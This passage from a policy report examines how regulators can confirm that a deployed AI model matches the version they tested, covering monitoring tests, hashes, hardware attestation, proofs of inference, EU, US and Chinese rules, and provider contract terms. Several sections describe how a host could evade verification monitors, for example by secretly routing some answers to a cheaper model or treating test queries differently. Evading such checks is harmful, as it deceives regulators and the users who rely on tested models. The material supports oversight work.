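An alarm means that the answers have probably changed, but the cause may be trivial. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. One change flagged by logprob tracking affected the word-pieces but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial update to the software that splits text into them. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every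 trial because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the difference mostly disappeared.

Changed settings can also look like a changed model. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to settings, such as the hidden instructions, could set off their test for some models, and the answers alone could not show whether the settings or the model had changed. This is only partly a weakness for a regulator, since new hidden instructions can matter as much as new weights.

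An alarm also does not show whether the model has become less safe, or worse in any other way, because none of these methods grades the answers. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate link, with distance accounting for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps. Two versions can both fail nearly every problem and still be far apart by this measure, because they can give different wrong answers. After an alarm, the ministry still has to rerun at least part of its own safety test to learn whether its earlier result holds.

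The absence of an alarm can be just as misleading. Chauvin and colleagues argue that nearly all realistic changes to a model will affect the first word-piece of its answer. That is plausible for new weights, but much less so for changes to the safety filters around them. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, the answer to "x" probably stayed the same, because "x" is unrelated to biology. A health ministry that relied on the cheapest monitor could have missed the change that mattered most to it. Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so the ministry could use it to monitor answers to a set of borderline medical questions, though this would cost more.

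### Where the methods can't be used

The cheapest methods depend on features that providers can withhold, such as logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried all the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 of 710 (23 per cent) returned logprobs. Providers can also make checks more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. For a test that needs only one token, this multiplies the output cost by 16.

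B3IT works on more endpoints, but not all. Chauvin and colleagues looked for nearly tied prompts on 131 of the cheaper endpoints and found at least one on 78 per cent. In an earlier search, they found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none for the same model on Amazon's service after almost 15,000 requests. They also found none for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first word it produced. The method also needs a low temperature, a setting that Google has deprecated in its Gemini API.

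The consumer apps that most people use are the hardest to monitor. They generally offer no logprobs or temperature setting, and their answers may depend on web searches or on what the app has stored about the user. A tester can still compare samples of text, but has to collect them through the app, from fresh accounts and with search turned off where possible. Collecting the 250 answers that Model Equality Testing needs costs almost nothing through an API, but doing it by hand, at one answer a minute, would take more than four hours for each check.

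A provider could also treat monitoring queries differently from ordinary ones, and a tester who sees only the answers can't rule that out without some form of proof from the provider.

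## Proving which model is being served

Statistical tests work best when the provider isn't trying to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a host that secretly answered some requests with a copy of a large Llama model whose weights had been rounded to make it cheaper to run. When the copy gave only 20 per cent of the answers, a test called Model Equality Testing flagged the host no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

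A tester needs the provider's help to rule out this kind of evasion. The provider can attach a version record to each answer, publish a content hash of the model, run the model on hardware that certifies what it has loaded, or supply a mathematical proof with the answer. The later methods require less trust but tend to cover less of the serving stack.

### Version records

A version record is a short list that the provider's software returns with every response. It could give version numbers for the weights, the hidden instructions and each safety filter, along with the numerical precision and the route the request took. The model field that APIs already return is a minimal version record. If the provider also signs the record digitally, anyone can confirm that it came from the provider and that nobody has altered it since.

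A signed receipt from the provider, stating what produced each answer, adds almost no overhead and can cover every layer, including the filters that stronger methods mostly miss. If an honest provider redirected a name or rewrote its hidden instructions, the tester would see the change in the receipt for the next answer. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the tester wants to detect. It would also miss faults that the provider doesn't know about. The signature is useful mainly because a provider caught serving something else could not deny what it had told the tester.

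### Content hashes

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. So a tester can record a model's hash on test day and compare it with a hash taken later, without keeping or even seeing the weights.

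Replicate, a model host, names each version of a model by its content hash and keeps old versions available through its API. A tester who records the hash can request that exact version months later, and if Replicate changes the model, the new version gets a new name. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 providers they examined.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the tester can verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit. This holds if Replicate calculates its hashes correctly and loads the version it names. If the model is open, the tester can download the weights and hash them independently, but still can't see which file the server is using.

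### Hardware attestation

Some processors can set up a protected area, a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can then sign an attestation, a statement of what it has loaded there. Cai and colleagues describe a way to do this for a language model:

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system.
2. That software checks the disk, which holds the program that runs the model.
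3. The program hashes the model's weights and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash.
4. The program creates an encryption key inside the protected area, so that nobody can swap the answers on their way to the user.
5. The processor signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker, and the tester compares the hashes with those of the published source code.

Anyone can check the attestation while the weights stay private. The protection also slows a busy service very little. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, speed fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3 per cent. With only one request at a time, which is rare for a busy provider, the loss was 15 per cent.

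An attestation covers only what is inside the protected area. If a provider runs its safety filter or its router on another server, it can change either one without affecting the certificate. An attestation also doesn't show that the certified software is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two break-ins at providers that use this hardware. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November after reaching an administrative function that had no password.

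The open-source program that NEAR AI uses to serve models has a function for updating the weights while it runs. A tester therefore has to check that nobody can replace the weights after the processor has certified them.

Attestation also moves the tester's trust from the provider to the chip maker. Song lists the risks, including stolen signing keys, faulty firmware and attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. This trust seems reasonable when the concern is ordinary commercial cheating, because a chip maker has little to gain from helping a host save money by serving a cheaper model. It is harder to justify for a government that suspects another state of interfering, since the main makers of these chips are American. The method also works only on particular chips, which do not include the Google TPUs that run some of Anthropic's Claude.

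### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. *Sable* (2026), a paper on one such system, notes that anyone can check such a proof at any later time.

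The difficulty has been the amount of computation required. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. On 2 November, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for the same number, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

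The table compares it with zkLLM, an earlier system measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and with FlashProve-Next, Song's own design. The researchers used different hardware and requests, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
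| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | 8 MB | 0.01 seconds |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. The provider also needs 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests. Proving every answer would take too much computing for any company, but a government test is small. For 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 chip could produce the proofs in under three hours, and the ministry could check them on an ordinary computer in about five hours.

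For everyday traffic, the ministry could ask the provider to prove which model produced a random sample of answers. If the provider used a different model for 5 per cent of its answers, 60 random checks would catch at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers the ministry will pick.

According to Song, FlashProve and similar systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds at every step. The two versions can diverge on long texts, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but the ministry would have to run its safety test on that version too. Pogorelec adds that the developers don't guarantee that the running code exactly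 matches the protocol they verified mathematically.

Song designed FlashProve-Next to prove ordinary floating-point runs. It commits the provider to its hidden instructions, number formats and rule for choosing words, so it covers more of the serving stack. To save work, it checks only a random sample of the calculations. At its default setting, it accepts an answer even if slightly under half of the computation was wrong. This is enough to catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, since nearly all of the computation is then wrong. Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. FlashProve-Next does not cover separate safety filters unless the provider commits to each one as a separate model.

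### Compact proofs for testers with the weights

Proofs can take much less computation if the tester has a copy of the weights. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while writing an answer. The fingerprint uses a type of hash that stays similar when the underlying numbers are similar, because tiny numerical differences between chips would completely change an ordinary hash.

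To check an answer, the tester runs the prompt and the finished text through the stored weights and compares the activations with the fingerprint. The model can process finished text all at once instead of word by word, so checking an answer can be up to 100 times as fast as writing it. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for an answer of 1,024 tokens. That is less than 1/2,000 the size of a FlashProve proof.

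The method detects changes of model, prompt or precision and tolerates a change of chip, but it can miss small edits to the prompt or the weights. The tester also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. For an open model at an outside host, it is probably the best value of all the methods. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on many different people's computers, already uses it. Validators check a random sample of the work and penalise contributors whose results fail.

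For a closed model, TOPLOC would require the company to give its weights to the government or an auditor. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* produces and checks a proof in milliseconds. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, which the company would be reluctant to reveal. The protocol also relies on assumptions about how different models behave, not just on cryptography.

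### A hash recorded in March

Suppose a health ministry tests a medical assistant on 2 March. The provider gives the ministry a hash for each of the assistant's four components, and the ministry asks for the hashes again on 2 September. The table shows the first four characters of each hash.

| Component | 2 March | 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Hidden instructions | b04a | e93f |
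| Safety filter | 51d8 | c26b |
| Serving software | a6f2 | 0b77 |

The hash of the weights is the same in September as it was in March. If the ministry has only the provider's word for the hash, the match shows only that the provider claims to be using the same file. If an attestation or a cryptographic proof supports the hash, the ministry knows that the weights are the same, so the provider has not retrained the model, replaced it or stored it at a lower precision. The ministry still doesn't know what ran in June, unless the provider kept a public log of its attestations, as some private inference services do.

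A ministry that had recorded only the first hash would have missed the other three changes. If the provider loosened the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter, many medical answers could come from a different model in September even though the main model's hash is the same. New hidden instructions could also change every answer without affecting that hash.

The other hashes show that something changed, but not how much it matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the hidden instructions changes their hash as completely as rewriting them does. If the instructions include today's date, their hash changes every day, so the provider should hash the text with the date left out. If the assistant searches the web, a hash recorded in March can't cover the pages it finds in September.

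### Trade secrets and routine changes

Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets. A hash of the weights doesn't reveal them, because nobody can work out billions of numbers from 64 characters. But hidden instructions are short enough that a competitor might guess the wording and check the guess by hashing it. The provider can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the text before hashing it.

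The objection is stronger for attestation. Cai and colleagues say the program running the model has to be open source, so that outsiders can verify what the certified code does. A provider that has invested heavily in fast serving software may refuse to release it. It could instead let a trusted auditor inspect the code privately and publish the hash of the approved version, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

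Routine maintenance is a bigger problem. The software company teemoon has reviewed every software package that NEAR AI has used in its protected machines since July 2026, and Miller counts dozens. If a certificate required an exact match of the whole stack, it would have lapsed every week or so. The requirement would also have discouraged NEAR AI from quickly fixing the flaw that the attacker used in November. With separate hashes, the ministry can instead require an exact match for the weights and use a cheap statistical check when only the serving software has changed.

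Comparing answers word for word would not be a good way to prove which model is being served. Cai and colleagues asked two open models 100 questions through outside APIs and on their own computers, with randomness turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

### Who offers this today

None of the 16 providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study returns a version record for the whole serving stack, and only Replicate names its models by content hash. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell attested inference, mostly for open models. Attested services are still a niche, and Miller estimates that they handle at most 0.5 per cent of the tokens that pass through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on how it could work.

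These services are meant mainly to protect customers' privacy, so a tester should check that the certificate covers the weights as well as the code. Few outsiders have examined the software closely. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let someone inside Venice read customers' answers.

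Cryptographic proofs are at an earlier stage. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and useful to auditors. The start-up Attestable launched in August with $20 million in funding. Its system is limited to 16,000 tokens and uses whole-number arithmetic for much of the calculation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress" and tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude.

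A ministry can therefore get this kind of evidence now for an open model by choosing a host that offers attestation or agrees to use TOPLOC. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would have to negotiate for any evidence beyond the version name.

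## What existing rules require when an approved product changes

Makers of cars and medical software also update their products after approval, and regulators handle this in three ways. They can approve one fixed version, so that an important change needs a new approval. They can approve a version together with the maker's planned changes. Or they can approve the maker's process for checking updates and examine only the updates that affect what they approved.

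Suppose a regulator has approved a health assistant that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. The provider then adds a hidden instruction to recommend seeing a doctor only if the symptoms seem severe. The model's weights stay the same. The change might prevent many unnecessary appointments, or it might delay treatment for someone who is seriously ill.

### Approving a fixed version

The European Union's AI Act mostly takes the fixed-version approach. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants and some medical software. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

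Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that, under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported the series it belongs to.

The definition covers the whole system, not just the weights. The new line in the health assistant's instructions could therefore be a substantial modification if it made the assistant worse at recognising urgent cases. Schnurr lists revised system prompts and reconfigured filters among changes that may affect compliance. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a change, so changes to the serving software can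 matter too.

It is much less clear how large the effect has to be. If the assistant goes from recognising 96 per cent of urgent cases to 94 per cent, it is unclear from the definition whether that "affects" compliance. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. Abraham and Bucknall make the same objection to legal terms such as "material change", which they say lawmakers rarely tie to a measurable change in behaviour.

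The EU's general guide to product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a modification does require a new assessment, the guide lets the maker reuse old tests for anything the modification didn't affect. The health assistant's provider would have to repeat the tests on urgent cases, but perhaps not those on cybersecurity.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Act's provision on conformity assessment, providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education and most other listed uses assess their own systems without an outside body. A company that rewrote its hiring tool's instructions would itself decide whether the change was substantial and, if so, reassess the tool. Medical software that already needs outside certification gets more independent scrutiny.

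A high-risk product can also change because its supplier changes something. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the tool needs a new assessment depends partly on whether such a swap was foreseen in the first one. The vendor may not have chosen the swap, as when Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model.

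Assessing each product separately can miss risks that arise between products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, which improves its scores for elderly patients. But the second system's alarm thresholds were set for the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

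### Approving planned changes in advance

The AI Act also allows for planned changes, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Most chatbots don't learn in this sense, because the provider retrains them and then releases a new version.

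The exclusion in Article 3(23) is broader because it covers any change that the first assessment foresaw or planned. Schnurr therefore thinks that a routine update under a plan declared in advance would probably not be a substantial modification. This gives providers a reason to describe their future changes broadly. A provider could exempt almost any rewording of the hidden instructions simply by reserving the right to revise them in its plan, particularly if it does its own assessment.

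The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more demanding version of this approach. Under a law passed in 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. According to guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the specific modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

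For example, the health assistant's maker might ask for permission to reword the assistant's advice on when to see a doctor, provided that the assistant still recognises at least 950 of 1,000 urgent test cases. The maker could release the update under the plan if the assistant recognised 970 cases, but not if it recognised 930. Setting the limit in advance avoids a later argument over whether a change was large enough to matter.

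A plan is less useful for emergencies. OpenAI could hardly have described beforehand the instructions it wrote in April 2025 to make GPT-4o less flattering. A maker could still get approval in advance for a type of emergency change, such as tightening a filter, with a limit on how many harmless questions the filter may block.

### Approving the update process

Carmakers send out too many software updates for an authority to examine each one. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries, therefore requires a carmaker to obtain a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years. The company must have a process for checking whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as steering or braking. If it does, the company must go back to the approval authority. It can release other updates without a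 new approval.

The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under the steering regulation. The maker keeps a record of the software versions each number covers, along with data for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval. If a software change requires a new or extended approval, the number changes.

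Under a similar rule, the health assistant's provider would have to ask whether the new line affected the approved behaviour. It clearly could, so the provider would need an extended approval and a new number. If the provider only corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, the number would stay the same.

This approach suits products that change often, such as OpenAI's chat-latest. But it depends on the maker recognising which updates matter, which OpenAI failed to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o. An honest company with an approved process could make the same mistake and release a similar update without seeking approval.

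### General-purpose models in the EU

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so it has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Schnurr notes that the rules on substantial modification are therefore difficult to apply to it. The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has set a threshold for when a company that modifies another provider's model takes on those duties.

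The threshold concerns training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk, the most capable category, and a third of 10²³ for others.

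The threshold, a third of 10²⁵, is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. A company modifying a model with 100 billion weights would therefore have to train it on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification. Writing a new hidden instruction takes no training, so it could never reach the threshold.

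The threshold also doesn't apply to the company that made the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts of the guidelines with the final text, any later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. By that reasoning, the retrained GPT-4o of April 2025 was still the same model. The original provider still has duties throughout the lifecycle, including keeping the technical documentation up to date.

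The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers updates in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. Such changes can include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model.

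The Code could therefore cover a new instruction or filter even if the weights stay the same. If a provider weakened a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, it would probably need to update its report first. The health assistant's new line probably wouldn't require an update, because the safety chapter concerns large-scale risks. The full reports go to the AI Office, so a ministry outside the EU can't rely on seeing them.

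A company can turn another company's general chatbot into a high-risk system by giving it a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It then becomes the provider of the new system and needs a conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the chatbot's provider to cooperate by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving targeted access for testing. But the chatbot's provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

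### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The July amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table combines the dates in those amendments with the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
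| Most other provisions, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rule on substantial modification has little practical effect yet because the amendments postponed the high-risk classification and requirements that Article 43 depends on, though not Article 43 itself. If the health assistant's provider added the new line today, it would not need a new assessment under the AI Act, but the EU's separate rules on medical devices might require one.

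A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on the market unassessed for years if its vendor made only minor changes. This gives the vendor a reason to describe its updates as minor, and the article doesn't explain whether many small updates can add up to a significant one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

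The new ban on intimate images works differently, because it depends on what a system can do. A provider may not market a system without adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it. The regulation's preamble lists content filters and safe prompt design among the possible safeguards. A provider that removed its image filter could therefore break the law even if the removal did not count as a substantial modification. A regulator could check compliance by testing the current product, without comparing it with an earlier version.

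### American and Chinese AI rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for this, but the larger developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

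Each large developer can choose its own threshold but must do so publicly. A developer could include changes to filters or count only further training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will probably work similarly, because the state revised it to follow California's law closely. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so neither is likely to lead to a new report on the health assistant.

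New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. If an update two months after the audit reduced the women's rate to 28 per cent, the ratio would fall to 0.70, but the employer could keep relying on the old audit for another ten months.

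Facchini traces this problem to a mismatch between the rule, which covers a class of hiring tools, and the audit, which describes one instance of them. The annual limit at least ensures that a result expires, which the AI Act's rule on substantial modification does not. The limit is also simple to enforce, because an inspector only has to check a date.

China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If the filed details change, the provider has ten working days to update them. The details include the type of algorithm and the form of the service, so rewording a hidden instruction would probably not require a new filing. A 2024 technical document that providers use to prepare for the assessment and filing also calls for another self-assessment after an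 important model update, and the provider decides which updates are important.

### Which rules would cover a new instruction or filter

In the table, the provider changes either the hidden instructions or a safety filter, but not the weights. The UN regulation covers only vehicle software, so its row describes what an equivalent rule for chatbots would require.

| Rule | New hidden instruction | New or looser filter |
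|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027 or 2028) | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test |
| EU compute threshold | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it materially affects the case on systemic risk | Same test, but more likely to apply |
| EU ban on intimate images | Yes, if it makes such images foreseeable without adequate safeguards | Same test |
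| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's own criteria | Same |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No, until the next annual audit | Same |
| China's filing rules | Usually only a self-assessment, if the update is important | Same |
| FDA, medical devices | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and is outside the plan | Same |
| Equivalent of UN Regulation 156 | New or extended approval if it affects approved behaviour | Same |

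When the requirements depend on the size of a change's effect, the provider usually makes the first judgment. This is hard to avoid because only the provider knows about the change beforehand. An authority can limit the provider's discretion by agreeing on a test and a passing score in advance, as the FDA does, or by running its own retest.

### When nobody has applied for approval

The medical and vehicle rules work because the maker needs permission to sell. A carmaker that hides an important update risks losing its approval, so it has a strong reason to report the change. A government testing a foreign chatbot on its own initiative is in a weaker position, because the provider has not applied for anything, may have no office in the country, and may not know about the test.

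Without an applicant, nobody proposes a plan of future changes or opens the update process to inspection. The government can still approve a fixed version, in the sense of publishing a result for the system it tested on a particular date. But it can't require the provider to report later changes, so it has to look for them itself.

The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its rules to any company that places a model or system on its market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office has the main responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems such as ChatGPT that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The July amendments allow it to order the company to give access to such a system, explain how it works and keep documents. A company that refuses to comply with an investigation can face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

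A smaller country could pass the same law, but a provider might leave its market instead of complying. China's rules let the authorities have foreign services blocked for breaking the law. But blocking is a crude response to a changed filter, because it would also take the product away from everyone who uses it safely.

New York City's approach may be more practical for a small state because the duty falls on the local employer. A government could similarly forbid its hospitals or schools from using an assistant that hasn't been tested recently. A hospital would have as much trouble as the ministry finding out about updates, but as a paying customer it could ask for notice of them in its contract.

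## Contract terms on stability, notice and the right to test

A hospital that wants notice of updates will have to negotiate for it, because providers' standard contracts don't include it. On 29 October 2026 Facchini collected 43 passages on model changes and retirements from the public documents of five developers and the model host Together AI. No company's contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it. Every company reserved the right to change or discontinue its service.

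Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Anthropic's terms allow termination for convenience on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises elsewhere before retiring a model. OpenAI's terms let customers leave if the company materially reduces what the service does, but that doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep the model it tested. Together AI does not guarantee stability unless an order form provides for it, so customers may be able to negotiate. Facchini read only public terms, and large customers may already have better ones.

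### Notice periods, stated and given

Most of the companies state in their documentation how much warning they give before they retire a model, but they can edit that documentation at any time. The table covers models released for general use, not previews, and combines Facchini's findings with Anthropic's own list of retirements.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given in a recent case |
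|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Unknown for DeepSeek-V3.1, removed on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash, none for gemini-3.7-flash |

Facchini could compare stated and actual notice in two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both companies gave half of what they had stated. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but gave no reason for retiring GPT-4.1 early. According to OpenAI's published list of retirements, it gave the same three months' notice on the same day for GPT-4o and two smaller models, but gave the full six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI often keeps to its stated period, but a customer can't tell in advance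 when it will.

Mistral has since given even less notice, although its *Model lifecycle policy* sets a minimum of one month even for experimental models. On 29 September 2026 it announced in its change log that OCR 4.0, which reads text from documents, and the experimental model Leanstral 1.5 would retire the next day. It may have emailed customers earlier, but an outside tester following the log had one day's notice.

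Anthropic has kept its promises about retiring models, but it has weakened them. The version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* from around September 2024 promised at least six months' notice for all but the oldest models. It also gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days' notice and gives a tentative date before which the company does not expect to retire the model. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced in 2026, compared with about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025.

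Google states no minimum for stable models. On 18 September 2026 it told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's change log. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, at the newer model's price.

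Another Google model, gemini-4-argon, came out on 13 October. On 1 December Google gave two weeks' notice that it would redirect the name to gemini-4-carbon, so the name will have referred to its original model for only nine weeks. A ministry that began a ten-week test on the release date would still be testing when the name switched to the new model. A ministry that starts late may be unable to get access, because Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model one month before retirement.

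### Terms that restrict testing

A government also needs permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their study restrict benchmarking in their terms; the other three are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses on competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

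Hosts can add their own restrictions. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so someone who tests a DeepSeek model there could break the host's terms even though DeepSeek doesn't restrict benchmarking.

A clause on competing products is probably a small risk for most ministries, because a safety test doesn't create a rival product. The clause is harder to interpret when a government also funds a national language model and might use the answers it collects to improve that model. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a health ministry. A ministry could settle the question by asking the provider to confirm in writing that its tests do not count as competing use.

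The restrictions may matter more to the universities and small testing firms that a government hires, because these testers can lose their accounts and few can afford a legal dispute with a large company. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall cite comparable protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

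Earlier, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had asked developers to promise voluntarily not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. A voluntary promise works across borders, whereas a small country may struggle to enforce its own safe harbour against a foreign provider. But a company can withdraw its promise, just as Anthropic shortened its notice period.

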